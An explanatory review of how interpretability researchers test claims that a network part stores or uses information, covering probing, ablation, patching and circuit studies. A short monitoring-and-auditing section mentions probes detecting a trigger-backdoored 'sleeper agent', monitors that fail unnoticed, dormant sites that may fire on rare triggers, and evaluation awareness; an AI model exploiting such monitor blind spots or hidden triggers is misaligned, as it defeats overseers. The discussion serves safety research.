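# Necessity, sufficiency and counterfactual use as standards for localization claims about neural networks

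## What a localization claim says and how it is tested

A localization claim is a statement that a particular part of a neural network stores a piece of information or produces a behaviour, for example that a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in its middle layers. Researchers use such claims to explain how a model produces its answers, and engineers use them to choose where to attach a monitor or which weights to change.

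Two kinds of experiment support most of these claims. In the first, researchers record a network's internal values and train a second, much smaller model to predict something from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019. In the second, which spread through language-model research from about 2020, researchers change an internal value while the network is running and record how the output changes. The two kinds of experiment often point to different parts of the same network, partly because a single sentence about location can stand for several different claims.

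### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, the list has 768 entries. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If h₍ℓ₋₁₎ is the stream after layer ℓ−1, then layer ℓ computes

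h′ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎), and then h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′),

leaving aside a rescaling step.

Attn is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions in the text and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream, so heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector (3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

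After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 makes one token about 33 times as likely as the other. Experimenters often report effects as changes in this difference because it shows shifts in the two tokens' relative probabilities even when the top answer stays the same.

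An activation is an intermediate value that a network computes for a particular input. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every input. A site is the part of the network that a claim is about: a layer, a head, a neuron, a token position, or a direction or subspace within an activation. A variable is the quantity supposedly located there, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the city a landmark is in.

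### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a site's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and reads a prediction from the result. Probing does not change the network's computation.

Ablation changes the run by replacing a site's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, then letting the remaining computation proceed.

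Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. In the source run, the experimenter gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation at one site. In the base run, the experimenter gives it "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at that site with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site matters for recalling where a landmark is. When the site is a single direction, given by a unit vector v, the patch changes only the activation's component along v. The new activation is the base activation plus (p_source − p_base)·v, where p is the projection of each run's activation on v.

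### Five claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "the model stores the landmark's city at layer 10". It could mean any of the following.

- Readable: a decoder of a stated kind can recover the city from the layer's activations.
- Necessary: the model stops giving the right city when the experimenter removes or replaces the layer's contribution in a stated way.
- Sufficient: the layer is enough to produce the right city. It is sufficient given the rest if restoring it alone brings the answer back in a run that had lost it, and sufficient alone if the answer survives the removal of everything else.
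- Used: in ordinary runs the city affects the output through this layer, so a different city would have changed the output by way of it. The full name for this is counterfactual use.

A fifth claim is that the layer is "editable", meaning that some change to its activations or weights makes the model give a desired answer. The experimenter's change need not resemble anything that happens in a normal run.

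Usage in the field is looser than this list. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active, which means it is sufficient by itself. But they test this by restoring the component's activation in a corrupted run, where the rest of the network still processes that activation. A success therefore shows only that the component is sufficient given the rest of the network.

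Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which has association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, then refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then that intervention has an effect under the conditions tested, but this doesn't establish the refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. That figure depends on how the annotators ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong results.

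### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues also describe a network small enough to check every claim by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden values (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

Let x = 3 in the base run and x′ = 5 in the source run, and suppose the inputs average 4. The hidden values are then (3, 0, 3) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. Without intervention, the base run outputs 3.

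| Test | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover x from the unit? | yes | no | yes |
| Output after setting the unit to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Output after setting the unit to its average | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Output after copying the unit from the source run | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Output of a run on x = 0 after copying in the unit's value for x = 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Output after zeroing the other two units | 0 | 0 | 3 |
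| Output after adding (x′ − x)/2 = 1 to the unit | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Unit h1 holds a perfect copy of x, so a probe on it would never make a mistake. But its output weight is 0, so changing h1 has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a site causally disconnected.

Unit h2 is 0 on every input, so no decoder can recover anything from it, and ablating or patching it only replaces 0 with 0. But its output weight is 2, so adding d to it raises the output by 2d. To change the output from x to x′, the experimenter adds (x′ − x)/2, here 1, and the network outputs 5, as it would if it had received x′. The information about the 5 came from the experimenter, who needed to know both x and x′ to calculate how much to add. Changing the weight from the input to h2 from 0 to ½ also changes the output, to 2x for every x. So h2 is steerable, or more broadly editable, even though it carries no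 information about the input. Makelov and colleagues call it dormant, meaning that swapping in the values it takes on real inputs makes almost no difference to the output, while some other value makes a large one.

Unit h3 passes all the tests. It also passes when the two runs swap roles. With an input of 5 and h3 held at 3, the output is 3, so the input's whole effect on the output goes through h3. The unit is also editable, since adding 2 to it gives an output of 5. The network uses only h3, but a direction that mixes h1 and h2 can pass the patching test that each of them fails separately.

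The claim that this network "stores x in its hidden layer" is true but too vague to determine which of the three units to watch, remove or change.

Trained models are harder to interpret, but in them too a component can pass some tests and fail others. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One case concerned adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five selected heads were necessary as a group, since zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Probes on the heads Quirke selected in this model distinguished the kinds of task with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy. Restoring the activation of the leading head at the prompt's positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then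 copied that head's state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a control prompt that itself asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The patch therefore carried general context and not the operation. Quirke leaves open whether some untested component carries the operation.

### Monitoring, editing and auditing

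Which claim has to be true depends on how it will be used. A monitor that raises an alarm when some variable takes a dangerous value needs a site where that variable can be read, and h1 would serve as well as h3. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. The probes distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where 50 is chance, without any account of how the trigger works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the field's shift from using probes to diagnose what is decodable to using them as active safety monitors.

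A monitor on a site like h1 could fail unnoticed. The output does not depend on h1, so further training could erase the copy of x there without changing any answers.

A probe that detects errors well may also be useless for correcting them. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination (false statements that a model makes up), steering the model by adding a vector to its activations did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did, but a probe can flag a hallucination before the model has produced its first word. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for errors on medical questions, with a correlation of −0.002 across individual cases between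 the probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

The direction that best predicts a variable is often a poor choice for editing or steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a geometric reason. Suppose a concept shifts two coordinates of an activation by equal amounts, and the second coordinate has four times as much unrelated variance. The best linear probe weights the coordinates 1 to ¼ because the second is noisier, but the concept shifts them 1 to 1. Adding the probe's vector to the activation therefore does not reproduce the concept's shift.

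A direction may also have little effect on anything downstream, as with h1. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by confining probes to the directions with the most influence on later activations. Steering improved by a median of 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama, and the probes detected their concepts nearly as well as before. Part of what the original probes had learned therefore helped predict the concept but had almost no effect on later activations. The opposite case, h2, is a problem for inferring a location from a successful edit, because edits to a model's factual knowledge can succeed in weights that do not hold the fact.

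Auditors usually need to know whether a model uses a piece of information, such as whether a model that ranks job applicants relies on their gender. Finding gender in the activations shows only that the model could rely on it. Barez and colleagues sketch an automated auditor that would also build a steering vector from the probe and test whether it changes the model's decisions. That test would show that h1 is inert, but it is still a test of editability, and a direction can be both readable and steerable even if the model doesn't use it in its normal decisions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes separate investigations of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One probes the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, and another inhibits them and examines the effects on the model's behaviour in test scenarios.

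h2 also matters to auditors who are looking for something hidden. No input can move h2 away from 0 in the three-unit network, but an auditor rarely knows whether that is true of a site in a large model. A site that was inactive on every test prompt might still respond to a rare trigger outside the test set.

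## What a decoder shows about a site

A variable is readable at a site if some decoder can predict it from the site's activations better than a baseline can. The answer depends on the site, the kind of decoder, the dataset and the baseline, so a readability claim that leaves one of them out is incomplete. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, measure readability as

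I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where R is the activation, T is the variable and V is the class of decoders that the researcher allows. H_V(T) is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can reach without seeing the activation, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest it can reach with it. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the right value. If singular and plural are equally common, guessing between them costs 1 bit per example. A decoder that is always right and fully confident costs 0, so the whole bit is readable.

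To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, saves the activation at the site for each one, and fits the probe's weights by gradient descent. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples. Training may not find the best probe in the class, so the score is a lower bound on what is readable.

Lasri and colleagues applied this to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and trained linear probes to predict whether it was singular or plural from the activation at its position. At the input, that position holds only a generic placeholder, and the probes recovered nothing. Their scores rose from layer to layer and were near the maximum by the middle of the network. That information must therefore have reached the position from other words, through attention.

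### Comparing a probe with a baseline

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

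| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest could have got most of its score by memorising. The choice of baseline can also change which site looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

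Other researchers disputed this use of random labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that a lookup table solves the control task almost perfectly, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A network's activations identify the word, so success on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe.

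Pimentel and colleagues kept the real task and weakened the input. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In six of eleven languages, BERT gave no more information about parts of speech than fastText. For grammatical relations between words, BERT gave more information in all eleven, but at most 12 per cent more. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are randomized.

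Control tasks are still in use. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but this holds only if the control accounts for the shortcut that the probe could have taken. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

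### Why an unrestricted decoder locates nothing

Suppose no two inputs produce the same activations at a site. Then some function g turns the activations back into the input. If a variable is a function f of the input, a decoder can recover it by computing f(g(activations)). Such a decoder would find a landmark's city by recovering the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activations and looking them up in its own table. It would work just as well on the input to the first layer, or on the activations of a network with random weights.

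Pimentel and colleagues make the argument using mutual information, which measures how much information an unrestricted decoder could extract from one variable about another. Processing a sentence S can't add information, so S contains at least as much information about a property T as BERT's activations do. If the sentence can be recovered exactly from the activations, the two amounts are equal.

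In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption that different inputs give different activations for transformers that read from left to right, the type behind most current chatbots. With probability one, different prompts produce different final states at the last token, so the states at all positions of any layer, taken together, also differ. The proof requires smooth activation functions, randomly drawn initial weights and a finite number of training steps. It does not cover networks with rounded (quantized) weights or networks deliberately built to give two tokens the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models.

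One decoder recovers the prompt exactly by working through the text one position at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof, so the remaining difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

If any decoder is allowed, readability therefore cannot distinguish one whole layer from another, though it can still distinguish smaller sites. A single neuron may lose most of the information in the input, and in a left-to-right model a token's activations contain nothing about the words after it. For whole layers, a readability claim is informative only because it limits the decoder. Researchers usually choose linear decoders. The network often multiplies the activation by a matrix next, so later components could easily use a linearly readable variable,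 but linear readability doesn't show that they do.

### A network that counts objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with patching in a 12-layer vision transformer. This type of network splits an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information for the final classification. Huang and Chang trained the network to count black squares and rectangles in images containing one to ten of them, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test images.

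The patching experiments used an image with two objects, A and B, and a second version of it with B removed. The network answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. Activations from one run were then copied into the other, one layer at a time.

- Copying the activation at B's location changed the answer to that of the source image, but only in the early layers.
- Copying the activation at A's location changed the answer in the middle layers, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, although A is in both images.
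- Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Linear probes for the count did not match the patching results. In the early layers they did poorly at every position. In the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on the CLS token, although patching that token did not yet affect the answer. Accuracy on the object patches was still climbing in those layers, and it exceeded 90 per cent only in the final layers, where patching those positions no longer had any effect.

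It is unsurprising that the object patches have no effect at the very end, because the classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only the CLS token. After the last layer, the other positions are disconnected from the output, like h1 in the three-unit network. The reason for the CLS result is less obvious. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers keep writing information from the patches into the CLS token, which would weaken the effect of a count patched in earlier.

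The middle-layer result shows that a site can matter even if a linear probe decodes it poorly, but not that the information there was undecodable. If copying A's activation changes the answer, that activation must have differed between the two runs, so some decoder could tell them apart. Lasri and colleagues point out more generally that a variable must be extractable from a site for the model to use it there, but that being extractable is not enough. The weak probes may also have had too little data, with only 750 training images for activations of 768 entries each. They also had to predict the exact count from a single patch, whereas copying the activation only had to move the answer by one.

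Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer patches do hold only a rough version of the count. Huang and Chang reduced an image of four objects to one rectangle, then copied in the rectangle's activation from the four-object run. The answer rose from 1 to 2. Adding one missing square's activation raised it to 3, but adding any two squares' activations did not bring it back to 4. They report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained network.

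### A network that extracts digits

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an explicit formula. Their network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give that digit of N written in base B:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the first step is 16¹ = 16. Then 255/16 ≈ 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 = 15. Three 10-layer transformers, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

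If the network follows the formula, the intermediate results should appear somewhere inside it, and linear probes found them. At the prompt position that holds D, the probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the quotient N/B^D, both before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. They predicted the final answer best late in the network, at an output position, with an R² of 0.94.

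Darade and Thorat checked two baselines. Linear regression directly on N, B and D did much worse, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotients and 0.33 for the answer. But probes on the untrained networks did well on the intermediate results, in some cases nearly as well as probes on the trained ones. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. Much of the probes' success on the quotients therefore came from the architecture and the way the input was presented rather than from training.

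To find out what the output positions use from the D position, Darade and Thorat replaced only the information that attention carries from there to the output positions, at every layer, with the corresponding information from a donor prompt. When the donor had a different N or B, the network kept its original answer every time. When the donor had a different D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. If the output positions had been using the quotient, changing N or B should have affected the answer too. A decoder can recover the quotient at the D position, but the output positions take only D from there.

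Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. About a fifth of the candidates were enough for 93.4 per cent accuracy, and these carried N, B and D to the output positions along mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers. The network may still divide and round there, so the formula remains possible even though the experiment rules out the quotient being sent from the D position.

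Much larger models show a similar gap. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested five models on recordings of emotional speech. On average, the models named the right emotion 47.4 per cent of the time, while linear probes on the state that produces the answer identified it 75.2 per cent of the time. Some of the readable information lay outside the directions that directly set the scores of the answer options. Swapping four such directions between recordings of different emotions changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did. The effect could be larger for information spread over more than four directions.

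### What probes can establish

In the digit study, probes suggested a hypothesis that patching then rejected. A probe's failure can also be evidence against a hypothesis, because a variable that is absent from a site can't affect the output through it. But the failure is conclusive only if the class of decoders includes every function that the rest of the network could compute from the activation. The failure of a linear probe, for example, doesn't rule out that the network uses the variable nonlinearly.

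A probe with a suitable baseline can test whether a network has learned something. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studied a transformer trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text includes the grid's state before and after each program, but not the states in between. Jin and Rinard asked whether the model represents those intermediate states.

Let acc(P, Q) be the accuracy of a probe for the hidden states under rules Q when the model's training text follows rules P. The real rules are M, and M′ is an altered set. Jin and Rinard require, among other things, that acc(M, M′) be at least as high as acc(M′, M). If the probe then does better on the real states than on the altered ones, acc(M, M) is greater than acc(M, M′), and therefore also greater than acc(M′, M). Training on the real rules must then have contributed to the probe's score. The method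 avoids training a second model on M′, so the researcher has to argue for the required inequality. Jin and Rinard conclude that their model did learn to represent the hidden states, but this does not settle whether it uses those states to choose the next action.

Monitoring only requires that a probe can read the information from the site, so the probe may even rely on memorised words, as long as it predicts correctly on the inputs it will be used on.

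### Keeping only the encodings that matter

Lasri and colleagues combined probing with an intervention, an approach they call usage-based probing. They start with a task that a model can't do without the variable, erase the variable as the probe finds it, and keep the encoding only if performance falls. Their task was choosing between verb forms such as "go" and "goes". If θ is the weight vector of a linear probe for number, they multiply the activation by

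I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the activation's component along θ. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe can recover the number.

Erasing grammatical number in this way reduced BERT's accuracy, so BERT was using a linear encoding of it. Erasing the subject's number at the subject's position reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing number at the masked verb's position did so only after layer 9. Yet probes could already decode number at the verb's position by the middle layers. Erasing it there before layer 9 presumably did no harm because attention could copy it again from the subject, much as later layers may refresh the CLS token in the counting network.

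Nouns and verbs also had separate encodings of number. Erasing the directions that probes had learned from verbs did no harm at the noun's position, and vice versa. A single probe trained on both could read number from either, so it would have hidden this difference.

This approach depends on how well the erasure works. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested several interventions on BERT's final layer, using separately trained probes. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated projection scored 0.33 for how completely it removed the subject's grammatical number. A related method, which changes singular to plural instead of erasing number, scored 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure has no natural target, since every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. If a model still performs well after an incomplete erasure, it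 may be using the information that remains.

### Redundant encodings

A probe-guided intervention can also fail because the network holds the same information twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an activation that contains two identical copies of a sentence's structure. The rest of the model uses the first copy, but a probe may rely entirely on the second. If a researcher changes the activation until the probe decodes a different structure, only the second copy changes. The model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use the structure. Repeated projection avoids this mistake, because once it has erased one copy, the next probe will find the other.

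Tucker and colleagues found signs of redundancy in BERT's activations. They split each 768-entry activation in half and estimated how much each half reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (a nat is about 1.44 bits) but only 2.7 for the whole activation, so most of the information was in both halves.

Tucker and colleagues address this redundancy with dropout probes. Training sets a random part of the probe's input to zero in each batch, which pushes the probe to use every copy of the information. An earlier study with ordinary probes had found no sign that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used syntax. Tucker and colleagues tested that model on ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Changing the activations to favour one reading or the other shifted the model's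 answers, much more with dropout probes than with ordinary ones.

A dropout probe is better at detecting use but worse at locating it. It changes all the copies together, so a shift in the output shows that the model depends on at least one of them but not which one.

Even dropout probes detected no use of syntax in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Changing the activations never moved the models' probabilities by more than 1 per cent. But for every prompt in that test, whatever its structure, both models answered that the second sentence followed, so the test was unlikely to detect any use of syntax.

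## What removing a site shows

To test whether a site is necessary for a behaviour, an experimenter has to put some other value in its place, because a network cannot run with a blank activation. The effect of the ablation is

effect = average over inputs x of [M(x) − M(x with the site set to r)],

where M is a measure of the behaviour and r is the replacement value. A site may be necessary under one choice of measure, replacement and inputs but not under another.

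Much of the evidence comes from a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. An ablation that reduced the logit difference to 1 on every sentence would remove most of the model's preference for the right name without lowering the number of right answers.

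### What to put in the site's place

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the behaviour survive if the site adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The site's average over a reference set of inputs | Does the behaviour depend on what varies at the site within that set? |
| Resample ablation | The site's value on another input, chosen at random | Does the behaviour survive if the site responds to the wrong input? |
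| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How much damage is unavoidable if the site can't respond to the input? |
| Subspace projection | The activation without its component along chosen directions | Does the behaviour depend on what those directions hold? |

Different ways of removing a site can give very different losses, even in the three-unit network described earlier, whose output is h3 = x. Suppose x is 3 or 5 with equal probability and the loss is the squared error. Zeroing h3 gives an output of 0 and an average loss of (9 + 25)/2 = 17. Setting h3 to its average, 4, gives a loss of 1. Resampling h3 gives the right value half the time and misses by 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 2. Yet all three methods remove the same information, which is everything h3 held about x.

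*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains such gaps by separating two effects of ablation. Ablation withholds information from the rest of the network, but it can also feed the network a false signal, which the paper calls spoofing. The best constant in this example is 4, which leaves an unavoidable loss of 1. The other 16 points under zero ablation, and the other point under resampling, come entirely from spoofing. Even the best constant may mislead the network a little, so optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't always eliminate it.

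Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2. They suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing removes along with the information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when the researchers used zero ablation to cut a model down to the parts a task needs, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

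With mean ablation, the reference set determines what information the experimenter removes. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. Every original sentence repeats one name, and the model needs this fact to choose the other name. An average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. An average can also be a value that no input would produce. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so that their average is at its centre.

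Resampling avoids this problem at the site itself, since some real input produced the value. But the value may still be inconsistent with activations elsewhere in the network.

Subspace projection, which Lasri and colleagues used to erase grammatical number from BERT, works like zero ablation on a smaller scale. If the erasure is complete, an experimenter can use it to test a claim about one variable, such as a subject's number or the carried 1 in an addition, without changing the rest of the site.

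### Damage that is not specific to the behaviour

Ablating a site can impair a behaviour even if the site has nothing to do with it. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant head can give later, relevant components an input unlike any they received in training. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) conclude in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a drop in performance after zero ablation cannot by itself show whether the unit mattered or the abnormal value caused the harm. Trying several replacement values helps, because damage that appears only with zeroing probably comes from the abnormal value.

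A site may also be necessary for a behaviour because the model needs it for everything. Testing for this requires measuring how removing the site affects a second behaviour. Quirke, for example, found that zeroing five heads hurt performance on clock arithmetic much more than on other kinds of prompt.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison on a larger scale, with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and science questions. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that is supposedly responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani estimated how much each unit mattered on each of 1,000 examples, using two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The top 10 per cent of units formed that example's circuit, and units that appeared in at least half of the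 examples' circuits formed the task's circuit.

They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on new examples. As a control, they zeroed a random set of other components of the same size and types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

Most of the circuits passed this test, although those for Boolean logic scored low. But removing components that every task needs would also do more damage than removing random ones. Li and Subramani therefore calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the average it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed in turn.

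| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (%) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific, but few of the neurons recurred across examples. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

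Part of the problem may lie in how the methods choose components. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits of heads and blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Some heads and blocks were still specific to their task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that were not in the other circuit of a pair, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

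Two circuits may do similar work if they share components or if each can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for grammatical tasks shared few components, yet they performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks such as reasoning.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

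Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which removing a site that the model uses makes little difference. Wang and colleagues ran into it while tracing how GPT-2 Small solves the indirect-object task. The model follows roughly three steps:

- Some heads detect that a name, here John, has appeared before.
- Other heads pass this on to the last position, which reduces the attention that later heads pay to John.
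- Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 attention heads. It kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated and the MLPs were left intact.

Of all the heads, the name movers had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers picked the eight with the most influence after the ablation and named them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four had not, and one of them normally copied the subject's name instead.

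This discovery led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test of whether a circuit is complete. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the proposed circuit and K a set of heads to remove. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, as in an OR gate. A researcher who finds one can show that it does the task, but won't know about the other. If K is the whole known circuit, then C without K does nothing while M without K still works, so the score is high. For the 26-head circuit, randomly chosen sets K gave low scores, but a search for damaging sets found one with a score of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Removing that set affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the 26 heads are not a complete account of how the model can do the task.

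### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers now use the term self-repair for cases where a behaviour partly survives after a component is removed because other components' contributions change.

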